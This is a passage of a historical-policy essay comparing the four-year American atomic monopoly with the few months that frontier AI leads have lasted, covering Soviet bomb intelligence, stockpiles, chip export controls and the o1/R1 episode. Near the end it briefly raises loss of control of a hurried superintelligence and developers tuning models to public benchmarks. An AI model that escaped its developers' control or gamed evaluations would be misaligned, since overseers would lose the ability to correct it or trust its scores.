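Willard Machle, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, blamed the ore estimates. On 29 September 1949 he complained to Hillenkoetter of an "almost total failure of conventional intelligence", meaning that estimates of Soviet uranium relied entirely on prewar geology. The Soviets had usable deposits the analysts did not know about, and the belief that they were short of ore led the analysts to discount the calcium. But the forecast date did not depend on ore as closely as Machle suggested. When the CIA raised its estimate of Soviet reserves in July 1948, it increased the number of bombs it expected by 1955 but left the most probable date of the first one at mid-1953. By July 1949 it estimated that the Soviets had at least 1,325 tons of uranium oxide, enough to fill reactor A about seven times.

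Houghton puts more weight on organization. After the war, officials argued for months over whether Groves's intelligence staff should go to the CIA's predecessor or to the Atomic Energy Commission, the new civilian agency that ran the American program. The commission then withheld information the CIA requested. Wallace Brode, a chemist who had worked on wartime atomic intelligence, took over the CIA's scientific branch in October 1947 and resigned a year later without ever getting the authority he needed. Steury reads Machle's memo as an attack on analysis rather than collection, but Houghton shows that Machle also blamed the CIA's collectors and the agencies that would not cooperate with the CIA. Machle had an interest in blaming others, because he had run the responsible office for nine months.

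Poor organization helps explain how the CIA could issue the memorandum of 20 September. It explains much less about why analysts rejected the calcium figures in June 1947, because those analysts reported the figures in the same document and so already had the information they needed to question the ore estimate.

Steury also suggests that neglect was to blame. None of the about 80 estimates that the Office of Reports and Estimates wrote between 1946 and 1949 was devoted to the Soviet bomb, and from 1948 the office was also dealing with the Berlin blockade and the Italian elections. But that count exaggerates the neglect, because a joint committee of the intelligence agencies had taken over the subject by the end of 1947 and reported on it every six months. Steury's suggestion that scientists ignored the Bitterfeld reports because they were used to hard data is unconvincing, since the reports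 included shipping records and chemical analyses, which are about as hard as secret intelligence gets.

Contempt for Soviet science was common in Washington. Herbert York, a physicist who had worked on the Manhattan Project, recalled a joke that the Soviets could not smuggle a suitcase bomb into America because they had not yet learned to make suitcases. Truman reportedly doubted that "those Asiatics" could ever build a bomb. Intelligence analysts took Soviet science more seriously, but their worst case was a Soviet project as fast as the American one, and nobody seems to have considered that it might be faster.

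Lowenhaupt called this attitude hubris. He wrote that it had not occurred to him and his colleagues that the Soviets might be planning with full engineering information, or that the American ore figures might be too low. He had helped make the mistake and had no obvious reason to exaggerate it. His explanation also fits the 1947 report better than the other explanations do. When evidence of a large Soviet program conflicted with the ore estimate, the analysts concluded that the program was failing.

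Even analysts who had believed the calcium figures would not have known how much Stalin was prepared to spend. Gordin points out that Groves correctly identified the Soviet project's main obstacles, such as scarce uranium and ruined industry. But Groves wrongly assumed that a poor country would not pay to overcome them. After the test, the CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* (1949) worked backwards and concluded that the Soviets must have had a production reactor since about October 1948, only four months later than the true date. It attributed their success to a top-priority program that had presumably begun in 1943. The crash program actually began in August 1945, so the estimate made the project look two years slower than it was.

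## What the monopoly was worth, and the American superiority that outlasted it

The Soviet test of August 1949 ended the American monopoly, but the United States still had nearly two hundred bombs. The Soviet Union had used its only bomb in the test and had none left. Over the next four years, the American numerical lead grew much larger.

A country with a monopoly on atomic bombs can use them without fear of atomic retaliation, even if it has only a few, while a country that merely has more bombs than its rival has to consider how the rival might retaliate. The United States had few bombs and few ways to deliver them during its monopoly, and by the time it had a large arsenal, the Soviets had a small one.

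### The stockpiles

The table's mid-year American figures come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*, and its year-end American figures come from Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, a table in a standard work of historical statistics. The Soviet figures are estimates from CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, which an Indian disarmament group posted online.

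| Year | United States, mid-year | United States, year-end | Soviet Union, year-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 | 5 |
| 1951 | 438 | 640 | 25 |
| 1952 | 841 | 1,005 | 50 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 1,436 | 120 |

The two American series seem to conflict, since the year-end figure for 1948 is more than twice the official one. But they refer to different dates. When the Department of Energy (2017) published the figures from 1962 onwards, it gave them for the end of each fiscal year, which fell on 30 June in the 1940s and 1950s. Each year-end figure is also exactly halfway between two successive official figures, rounded up where necessary. For the end of 1948, for example,

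(50 + 170) ÷ 2 = 110.

The year-end series almost certainly derives from the official one, so it is not independent evidence. The official figure for 1945 must refer to a date later than 30 June, because the first bombs were not ready until July. Some tables give lower totals for the early 1950s. For example, *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (Norris and Cochran, 1997) lists 1,000 bombs at the end of 1953 because its table covers only those for strategic bombers.

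The Soviet figures are much less certain. The competing estimates of total Soviet warheads that Johnston (2007) lists in *Nuclear Stockpiles* all come from an American environmental group or from graphs that American officials presented. The 1949 figure may be too low, because Holloway says in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* that the Soviets had enough plutonium for a second bomb on 1 November and for a third on 28 December. The 1951 figure may be too high, since Burr says the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of that year and did not produce them in quantity until 1953.

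None of these corrections would change the overall picture. The American advantage grew from a little over 230 bombs at the end of 1949 to about 1,300 at the end of 1953, although the ratio of American to Soviet bombs fell to 12 to 1. According to the official figures, the average yield of American bombs also rose, from about 25 kilotons in 1949 to 62 kilotons in 1953.

### How little the United States could use at first

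In September 1945 the US Army Air Forces told Groves they wanted at least 123 atomic bombs and ideally 466. The stockpile reached 123 in early 1949 and 466 in the second half of 1951.

Bombs in the stockpile were usually kept as parts. Assembly teams had to build the mechanical assembly from the casing, explosives and electrical equipment, and add the nuclear core. In April 1947 the United States probably had enough parts for seven bombs, none of them fully assembled. Fissile material was in shortest supply. Norris and Cochran report that in June 1950 the United States had 688 mechanical assemblies but perhaps only 292 nuclear components, close to the official count of 299 bombs.

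The bombs were so large that the Air Force had to modify bombers to carry them. The counts of modified aircraft in the table are also from Norris and Cochran. The B-50 was an improved B-29, and the B-36 was a much larger bomber with a longer range.

| Date | B-29 | B-50 | B-36 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 1946 | 23 | – | – | 23 |
| 1 March 1947 | 35 | – | – | 35 |
| 1 December 1948 | 38 | 18 | 4 | 60 |
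| Mid-January 1949 | 66 | 38 | 17 | 121 |
| 1 January 1950 | 95 | 96 | 34 | 225 |

These bombers needed crews trained with the weapon, and few such crews existed before 1948. The number of suitable aircraft doubled in the six weeks after 1 December 1948, so the United States could make a large atomic attack only in roughly the last eight months of its monopoly.

Hardly anyone knew how small the stockpile was. In a January 1949 speech quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010), Senator McMahon, the chairman of Congress's atomic energy committee, asked whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred, and said only a few officials knew. The secrecy probably helped the United States, because its arsenal looked more formidable to anyone who did not know how small it was.

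Military planners doubted that even a larger stockpile would win a war. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes a series of plans that all opened with an atomic air offensive against Soviet industry, with targets much like those American bombers had attacked in Germany and Japan. In May 1949 a military committee studied atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities. It concluded that the attacks would destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry but would not defeat the country, and might even unite its people behind the government.

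The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, built this conclusion into the war plan they approved that December. As Holloway describes the plan, they expected the Soviet army to take Western Europe despite the bombing. The Western allies would try to hold Britain and North Africa, then fight their way back into Europe in campaigns like those of 1944 and 1945. Soviet planners seem to have expected much the same war.

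### What the monopoly achieved in diplomacy

Truman bombed Hiroshima mainly to make Japan surrender, but Holloway thinks he also believed the bomb would help him deal with Stalin. The first opportunity came in September 1945, when foreign ministers met in London. The Americans hoped the Soviets would be more willing to compromise over the postwar settlement, but the Soviets were more stubborn. Stalin expected the United States to use the bomb to pressure him, and he thought any concession would invite more pressure. In December he described his policy to his closest colleagues as "tenacity and steadfastness".

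The monopoly also did not lead to an agreement on controlling atomic energy. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations, under which an international authority would own or control the world's atomic materials and plants. As Wellerstein recounts in *Liminal 1946* (2013), Baruch had changed an earlier American proposal in ways that Oppenheimer and others thought would wreck it. Baruch wanted countries to agree in advance on penalties for violations, and he wanted the United States to keep its bombs at first.

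The United States had about nine bombs at the time, so the Soviets had more to fear from American knowledge and factories than from the bombs themselves. If both countries had accepted the plan, the Americans could still have rebuilt their stockpile within a few years, while the Soviet Union would have ended its program before learning how to build a bomb. The Soviets objected to the arrangements for verifying compliance, and the negotiations deadlocked. A more generous plan might well have failed too, because Stalin's crash program was already ten months old and he had shown no sign of wanting to stop it.

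The monopoly seems to have made little difference in Eastern Europe. Stalin installed communist governments in the countries his army occupied. In February 1948 communists took full control of Czechoslovakia, which was already supplying the Soviet atomic project with uranium. The United States could not credibly threaten to start an atomic war over who governed Czechoslovakia or Poland, and Truman never explicitly threatened the Soviet Union with atomic weapons.

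In June 1948 the Soviets cut the roads and railways to Berlin's western sectors, and the Western allies began supplying them by air. In July Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe to suggest that the United States would defend Western Europe with atomic weapons if it had to, though none of these planes could carry an atomic bomb. Stalin kept up the blockade for another ten months but did not attack the supply planes. Holloway thinks the bomb made Stalin both more cautious and less willing to compromise, which fits his conduct in Berlin. But Stalin also had good reason to avoid another world war three years after the last one, so it is hard to know how much of his caution was due to the bomb.

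The monopoly had a clearer benefit in Western Europe. Americans thought the bomb offset the much larger Soviet army, and this made them more willing to promise to defend other countries. In April 1949 the United States signed the North Atlantic Treaty, which created NATO. The monopoly ended less than five months later and the treaty survived, so it did not depend on the Soviets having no bombs.

### The closing window and talk of preventive war

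A country that knows its advantage is temporary may be tempted to fight before losing it. The historian Marc Trachtenberg calls the American nuclear lead a "wasting asset" in his study of the years from 1949 to 1954. He argues that officials worried a great deal about what would happen once the Soviet arsenal grew, and that some seriously considered forcing a confrontation first. He also finds that American policy grew bolder as the United States rearmed in the early 1950s, so the Soviet test did not simply end the American advantage.

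Some officers had thought this way since 1945. General Orvil Anderson wrote in an official report on the bombing of Japan that an enemy committed an act of war by building a force meant to destroy the United States, so attacking that force first was a form of defense. The board that evaluated the 1946 atomic tests in the Pacific reached a similar conclusion in December 1947 and said Americans should reconsider what they counted as aggression. When the Joint Chiefs sent the report to Truman, they marked the relevant paragraphs and told him the decision was political and therefore his. James Forrestal, the secretary of defense, pointed out that the board wanted a law making it the president's duty to order an atomic strike to prevent an atomic attack.

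Gentile goes a little too far in counting all of this as support for preventive war. Attacking a country that is about to strike is different from attacking one because it may be dangerous in five years. The board was mostly concerned with the first case. Anderson's argument covered the second as well, since it could apply to any country that built long-range bombers.

The idea became a public issue in August 1950. Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said in a speech in Boston that the United States should be willing to pay "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". The government disowned the speech. Soon afterwards Anderson, who now ran the Air War College, recommended a preventive war in an interview, and the head of the air force removed him.

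Truman wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile thinks the American ideal of never striking first kept preventive war from becoming policy. That ideal mattered, but a preventive war was also a poor military option. In 1947 the United States had too few bombs and bombers to destroy the Soviet atomic project, and American intelligence did not know where much of it was. By 1950 the United States had enough bombs to do enormous damage, but the Soviets had a few bombs too, and American planners expected them to respond by overrunning Western Europe.

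### The American response to the Soviet test

On 31 January 1950, five months after the Soviet test, Truman announced that the United States would develop the hydrogen bomb. It uses a fission explosion to set off fusion, the joining of light nuclei, and can be far more powerful than a fission bomb. Los Alamos had been studying the idea since the war but still had no workable design. According to the military-history website Weapons and Warfare, leading American scientists bitterly opposed building a weapon that could destroy whole cities. Truman felt he could not let the Soviets build one first.

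The United States first tested a full hydrogen bomb design in November 1952, with a yield of 10 megatons, or 10 million tons of TNT. A 1954 test produced 15 megatons, more than a thousand times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. In August 1953 the Soviets tested the layered design that Sakharov had proposed, but Holloway considers it only an intermediate type. They first tested a bomb comparable to the American one in November 1955. By that measure the American lead in hydrogen bombs was three years, a year shorter than the lead in fission bombs.

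The United States also greatly increased its production of fission bombs, only partly because of the Soviet test. According to the Department of Energy, it built 123 weapons in the fiscal year ending in June 1949, 264 the next year and 644 in the year ending in June 1952. New plants for fissile material take years to build, so most of the first increase must have come from decisions made before the test. The second increase came late enough that the test could have contributed.

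Truman also ordered a review of American strategy, and officials submitted the resulting paper, NSC 68, in April 1950. NSC 68 warned that the Soviets might be able to launch a surprise atomic attack on the United States by 1954 or 1955, and it called for quickly expanding all the armed forces. Burr describes the Soviet test as one of several reasons for the paper. Another was the communist victory in China in 1949. The proposed spending seemed unrealistic until North Korea invaded South Korea in June. By 1953 the American defense budget was three times what it had been in 1950, more because of the Korean War than the Soviet bomb.

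American officials had expected the first Soviet bomb later than it came, and they now overestimated how quickly the Soviets would build more. In October 1949 the air force estimated that Soviet bombers could already deliver atomic weapons to the northwestern United States and return home. At that point the Soviets did not have enough plutonium for a second bomb.

### Whether the Soviet bomb led to the Korean War

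Kim Il Sung, the leader of North Korea, needed Stalin's approval to invade the South. Burr says the Soviet bomb emboldened Stalin to give it. He cites the Russian scholar Evgueni Bajanov, who wrote that Stalin "was now more confident of the Communist bloc's strength".

The timing makes this doubtful. On 24 September 1949, nearly four weeks after the test, the Soviet leadership still told Kim not to attack because North Korea was not ready militarily or politically. Stalin told Kim on 30 January 1950, after the communists had won in China, that he was willing to help. When Kim visited Moscow that spring, Stalin explained that the Chinese could now give more attention to Korea. Holloway concludes that the Chinese revolution mattered more than the bomb. He also doubts that Stalin thought the balance of atomic forces had changed much, since the Soviet Union had enough plutonium for only two more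 bombs by the end of 1949. Bajanov's phrase could refer to China as easily as to the bomb.

The Soviet bomb may have had more effect on China's decision to enter the war later in 1950. Some Chinese leaders feared that the United States would use atomic weapons to avoid defeat. Others replied that it would not dare, because China's Soviet ally had the bomb too. Stalin encouraged them by telling Mao that the United States was not ready for a "big war". The Soviet Union probably had fewer than ten bombs at the time, but even those gave the Chinese who wanted to fight an argument they could not have made two years earlier.

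Korea also showed how hard it was to use a large nuclear superiority. The United States had more than 300 bombs when China entered the war, but its forces still lost ground badly. On 30 November 1950 Truman gave the impression that General Douglas MacArthur, the commander in Korea, might be free to use the bomb. Attlee flew to Washington to seek reassurance that only the president could make that decision. In April 1951 Truman sent nuclear weapons to Guam, the first to leave the country since 1945, in case the Soviet Union joined the war. He withdrew them in July.

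American officials studied using atomic bombs in Korea several times and found problems each time. Korea had few good targets. Dispersed troops would survive an attack, and the bombs might also hit UN forces. Bombing Chinese cities or bases in Manchuria could start the larger war that Washington was trying to avoid. The NATO allies strongly opposed using the bomb, and using it on Asians a second time would have damaged the American position in Asia.

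The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) argues that no American president facing a real prospect of nuclear war has believed that the country could safely dominate such a war. The think tank opposes current American nuclear policy, and Korea supports its case only in part. Most of the objections to using atomic bombs in Korea would have applied even if the Soviets had had none. A longer monopoly would have removed the danger of Soviet atomic retaliation, but the targets would have been no better and the allies would still have objected.

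Eisenhower, who became president in January 1953, was more willing to consider using atomic weapons in Korea. His administration hinted that it might use them and sent some to Guam. He later claimed that the threat had brought about the armistice of July 1953. Holloway, relying on evidence from Russian archives, thinks Stalin's death in March was the key event.

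## How long leads in frontier AI have lasted

The American atomic monopoly lasted 49 months. Since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, no AI company has stayed ahead for nearly that long, and rivals have often matched a leading model within about six months. AI leads are harder to date than the atomic one because no single event shows that a rival has caught up. Researchers must choose which tests to use and how close two scores must be to count as equal, and those choices can change the measured lead by several months.

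### Who holds the top position

Much of the evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from more than 50 benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one score. GPT-4 scores about 126, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150.

GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. Between then and June 2026, 17 models held the top position, for a median of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 held it the longest, for 98 days.

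Seven weeks underestimates how long a company leads, because the model that takes the lead often comes from the company that already had it. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before o1 replaced it, and OpenAI stayed ahead for 194 days in a row. Epoch AI also counts any higher score as a change of leader, even if the difference is within the margin of error. Counting only clear improvements would lengthen several of the leads.

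### How far behind the followers are

Most estimates of how long rivals take to catch up compare closed and open-weight models. Developers keep a closed model on their own computers and let customers use it over the internet. With an open-weight model, they publish the weights (the numbers learned in training) so anyone can download and run it. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed, so the comparison also roughly measures the gap between the two countries.

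Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged behind the leading model by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. It recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations.

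That test is generous, since a model can pass it while probably still being worse. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the lag grew to six months. The difference in scores points the same way. It averaged 8 points, and the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, 8 points take

8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 7 months.

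Six or seven months is therefore probably a better estimate than four.

The lag also depends on when it is measured. Moonshot, a Beijing company, released its open-weight Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, with a score of 151.6. Closed models had passed that score on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, so K2.6 was five months behind at release. By 28 May, the passage of time alone had increased the lag to more than six months.

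In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which puts the lag in hacking ability at four to seven months. The four-month figure comes from 70 narrow tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. On these, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February.

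The higher figure comes from simulated networks that a model has to attack without human help. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI gives this result less weight because it has few such networks. AISI also can't tell whether a stalled model lacked hacking skill or couldn't keep a long task going.

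The table lists these results alongside other estimates. AISI made the two that cover 2025 releases and GLM-5.2, and Epoch AI made the rest. The last two come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. In its comparison of China with the United States, Epoch AI treated models within one point of each other as equal.

| Follower | Period or date | What the tests cover | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
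| Open-weight models | January 2023 to October 2025 | General ability | 3 |
| Chinese models | 2023 to about the end of 2025 | General ability | 7 (range 4 to 14) |
| Open-weight models | Releases of January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 |
| Open-weight models | January to May 2026 | General ability | 4, or 6 by the stricter test |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Open-weight models | September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 |
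| GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

These figures show no clear trend. AISI's two estimates suggest that the gap in hacking ability narrowed. The October figure is back at six to seven months, but it is based on an index that Epoch AI built from about fifteen benchmarks, and the methods differ too much to show that the gap widened over the summer.

An average can also hide large jumps. The longest lag between China and the United States was the 14 months it took a Chinese model to pass GPT-4. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest gains in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI warned that its July estimate did not predict when open-weight models would match them. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models.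 According to The Decoder, the two institutes then tested Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, and found that it was also far behind the leading American models.

### What benchmarks miss

Accounts of China's position in the second half of 2026 differed widely. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July but ninth by September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In early October, an analyst quoted in The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) put China 3% behind, a record-low gap, based on LiveBench scores of 81.1 for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and 83.4 for Anthropic's best model. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gave the best Chinese model 47 points on another index and Anthropic's best 65, a gap of 28%.

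New American models account for part of the difference, and the compilers of the second index had recently changed their method. A percentage gap in scores is also a poor guide to how many months one model trails another. When the leading models have nearly mastered a test, their scores are close together even if the models differ a lot on harder work. Tom's Hardware forecasts that the Chinese lag will reach as much as nine months.

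Epoch AI mentions two problems that make the measured lead shorter than the true one. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers optimize more aggressively for the public ones, and the leading closed developers don't always release their best models. However, AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them, which would make its measured lead too long.

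Benchmarks are also an imperfect guide to whether people can use a model for real work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did anything economically valuable with DeepSeek's R1, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow. "Nobody" is surely an exaggeration, but the practical gap may have shrunk even though the measured lag hardly changed. Many customers will also accept a model that is half a year behind if it is much cheaper. One attempt at AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

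### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model it had trained to reason at length before answering. On 20 January 2025, 130 days later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which worked in much the same way, and published its weights.

OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, disclosed the general approach, reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good results. Graphs showed accuracy on competition mathematics rising steadily with more training and with more time to think about each problem. OpenAI included a few complete examples of the model's reasoning but left out the algorithm, the training problems and the way it scored answers. Customers saw only a summary of the reasoning, and OpenAI gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the rest.

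Rivals could learn more from the product, which showed that the approach worked well enough to sell. OpenAI charged for the hidden reasoning by length, so customers could also see how much the model did on each problem. But they could not tell whether OpenAI had scored every step of the reasoning or only the final answer, or whether o1 searched through many possible lines of thought, as a chess program does. DeepSeek tried both step-by-step scoring and search, and reported in its R1 paper that neither had worked well.

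The method that did work was simpler. DeepSeek started with V3, a language model it had already built, and gave it mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. The model received a reward for a correct answer and for laying out its work in the required format. For each problem it wrote a group of answers, and the training algorithm compared each answer's reward, *r*, with the rest of the group:

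advantage = (*r* − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If 4 of 16 answers are correct and a correct answer earns 1 point, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the reasoning behind the correct answers more likely and that behind the wrong ones less likely. Over thousands of rounds, accuracy on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%, and the model began to write longer chains of reasoning without anyone showing it how. DeepSeek then used worked examples and further training to make the reasoning readable.

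DeepSeek had published this algorithm in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, so it had part of the method before it saw OpenAI's product. After R1 came out, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, acknowledged that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. OpenAI also suspected DeepSeek of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Even if that is true, o1's reasoning was hidden, which made it the hardest part for DeepSeek to copy.

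The length of OpenAI's lead depends on what counts as catching up. In DeepSeek's own mathematics tests, R1 matched the full version of o1, which OpenAI had released to outside programmers 34 days earlier, on 17 December 2024. On the ECI, a broader measure, the updated R1 of 28 May 2025 scores within half a point of o1, so by that measure DeepSeek had caught up within 162 days. OpenAI must have had the method for some time before September 2024, and it had already announced o3, a stronger model than o1, when R1 appeared.

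Rivals took much longer to match GPT-4. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis based on the WeirdML benchmark, found that the first open-weight equivalent of GPT-4 came more than a year after the original. A plausible explanation is that matching GPT-4 took an enormous amount of computing power, while DeepSeek could add o1's method cheaply to V3, a model it already had. DeepSeek later said the reinforcement learning for R1 cost $294,000, excluding V3, salaries and failed experiments. If that explanation is right, a lead based on an idea is likely to be short, and a government that wants a longer one has to restrict rivals' access to computing power.

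### Chip controls

The United States has tried to do this since October 2022 by controlling exports of the most advanced AI chips, most of which Nvidia designs. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that its October 2022 and October 2023 rules restrict China's ability both to buy advanced chips and to make them. The 2022 rules left a large gap by allowing chips with slower connections to one another. Nvidia made such a chip for China, the H800, and DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 of them. The 2023 rules covered the H800. In December 2024, new rules added the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, the aim was to delay China's development of advanced AI.

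The US both loosened and tightened its chip controls in 2026. In January BIS agreed to consider licenses to sell China the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip, case by case. The controls applied only to shipments of chips, so Chinese companies had come to get around them mainly by renting the same chips in data centers abroad, in Malaysia for instance, and using them over the internet. In November BIS issued a rule that it said would stop companies from doing this (BIS, 2026).

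The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out the terms. Suppliers anywhere in the world need a license if they know that their chips will go to a data center that gives a company based in China access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The figure for a chip is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An Nvidia H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 15,840 units, so the limit is about

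12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 760 chips.

Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. At 40% of full speed, which is fairly typical, 760 H100s would take over seven months to perform that many. A Chinese company could still rent enough chips for experiments and small models, but hardly enough to train a new flagship.

The rule also covers chips already in place. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), some operators that already serve Chinese companies need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that BIS will decide these cases one by one, so the effect depends on how many it approves. The rule also requires licenses for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, partly because the US government suspected that chips were passing through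 some countries to China.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced they had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. These figures show that smuggling was substantial, but the center's range is too wide to tell how much it helped any one developer.

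The best evidence of delay is recent and comes from unnamed sources. According to a Reuters report in The Business Times (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*), Z.ai missed its November release date for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, and the new rule could push the release into 2027. The rule took effect only on 19 November, so it can't explain much of the delay so far. One source blamed better American safeguards against distillation for part of it. Moonshot is more exposed to the rule because it rents most of its computing abroad. It has released a major model every six months since July 2025, but expects to need a year or more between releases if it loses all access to overseas computing.

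A longer interval between releases would increase a company's average lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier as before. A model falls further behind every day until its successor appears, so with *T* months between releases, a company is on average *T*/2 months further behind than on release day. Going from 6 months to 12 would add three months to the average lag. That would be a large change when the lag is about half a year, although other Chinese companies might release models in the meantime.

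China's main substitute is Huawei's Ascend chip. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to use it. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, calls 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs, and says China still can't make enough of them. Moonshot has been looking to rent computing power in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors.

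The controls have not stopped Chinese companies from staying within a year of the frontier, but nobody knows how close those companies would have come without the controls. The wartime attempt to buy up the world's uranium had a similar aim, but it failed because uranium was too common and a first bomb needed too little of it. Advanced chips come from a few factories that depend on equipment from a few countries. AI companies also need more chips for every larger model, and still more for inference (running models for users), so a single find like the barrels at Neustadt-Glewe would not supply them for long. But chips, unlike uranium, can be rented and used remotely. The controls largely allowed this for four years, so their record up to November 2026 may understate what a stricter policy could do.

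### Whether a lead could become permanent

Half a year is a short lead at AI's present rate of progress. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that progress could become much faster. Once AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, he wrote, a company could run millions of copies and compress a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less. At ten times the present pace, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at today's rate. Aschenbrenner thought that even a lead of months could then be decisive in war.

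A rival that automated its own research six months later would still be only six months behind. To make the lead permanent, the leader would have to use it to do something the rival could not later undo, such as disabling the rival's weapons or computers. The argument therefore holds only if research accelerates greatly and a government is willing to use the result quickly. The United States held an actual monopoly for four years and did not use it to stop the Soviet project.

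AI companies offered some evidence in 2026 that the acceleration had begun. Anthropic reported in September that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, though it rated this with its own models. OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people still had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results.

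Progress at the frontier has not visibly accelerated as companies have used AI for more of their research. Epoch AI found that the leading score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen in a straight line since September 2024. That rise is more than twice as fast as the 6 points a year of models without reasoning, but the gain came from o1's method, and the rate has not increased since. This is weak evidence, because a steady rise in the index could correspond to an accelerating rise in what models can do. Still, nothing so far suggests that a leader is using its own AI to pull further ahead.

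Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state would sabotage a rival it saw was about to gain permanent dominance. It would start with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs and, if necessary, go as far as bombing data centers. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and think it already describes relations between the great powers. Sabotage requires the state to notice its rival's progress in time. Large data centers are easy to see, but software that speeds up research inside them is not, and a state could miss it as the CIA missed how close the Soviets were to a bomb. A state that feared noticing too late might attack too early, over a program that was no real threat.

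In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman start from similar premises but conclude that the United States and its rival would both do better by not racing to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman reply that, if so, a rival would have strong reason to go to war before losing, and a hurried developer would be more likely to lose control of the system. They add that even a successful race would leave enough power in a few hands to endanger democracy. They think each country would race only for fear that the other was racing, so an agreement would depend mainly on whether each could verify that the other was holding back.

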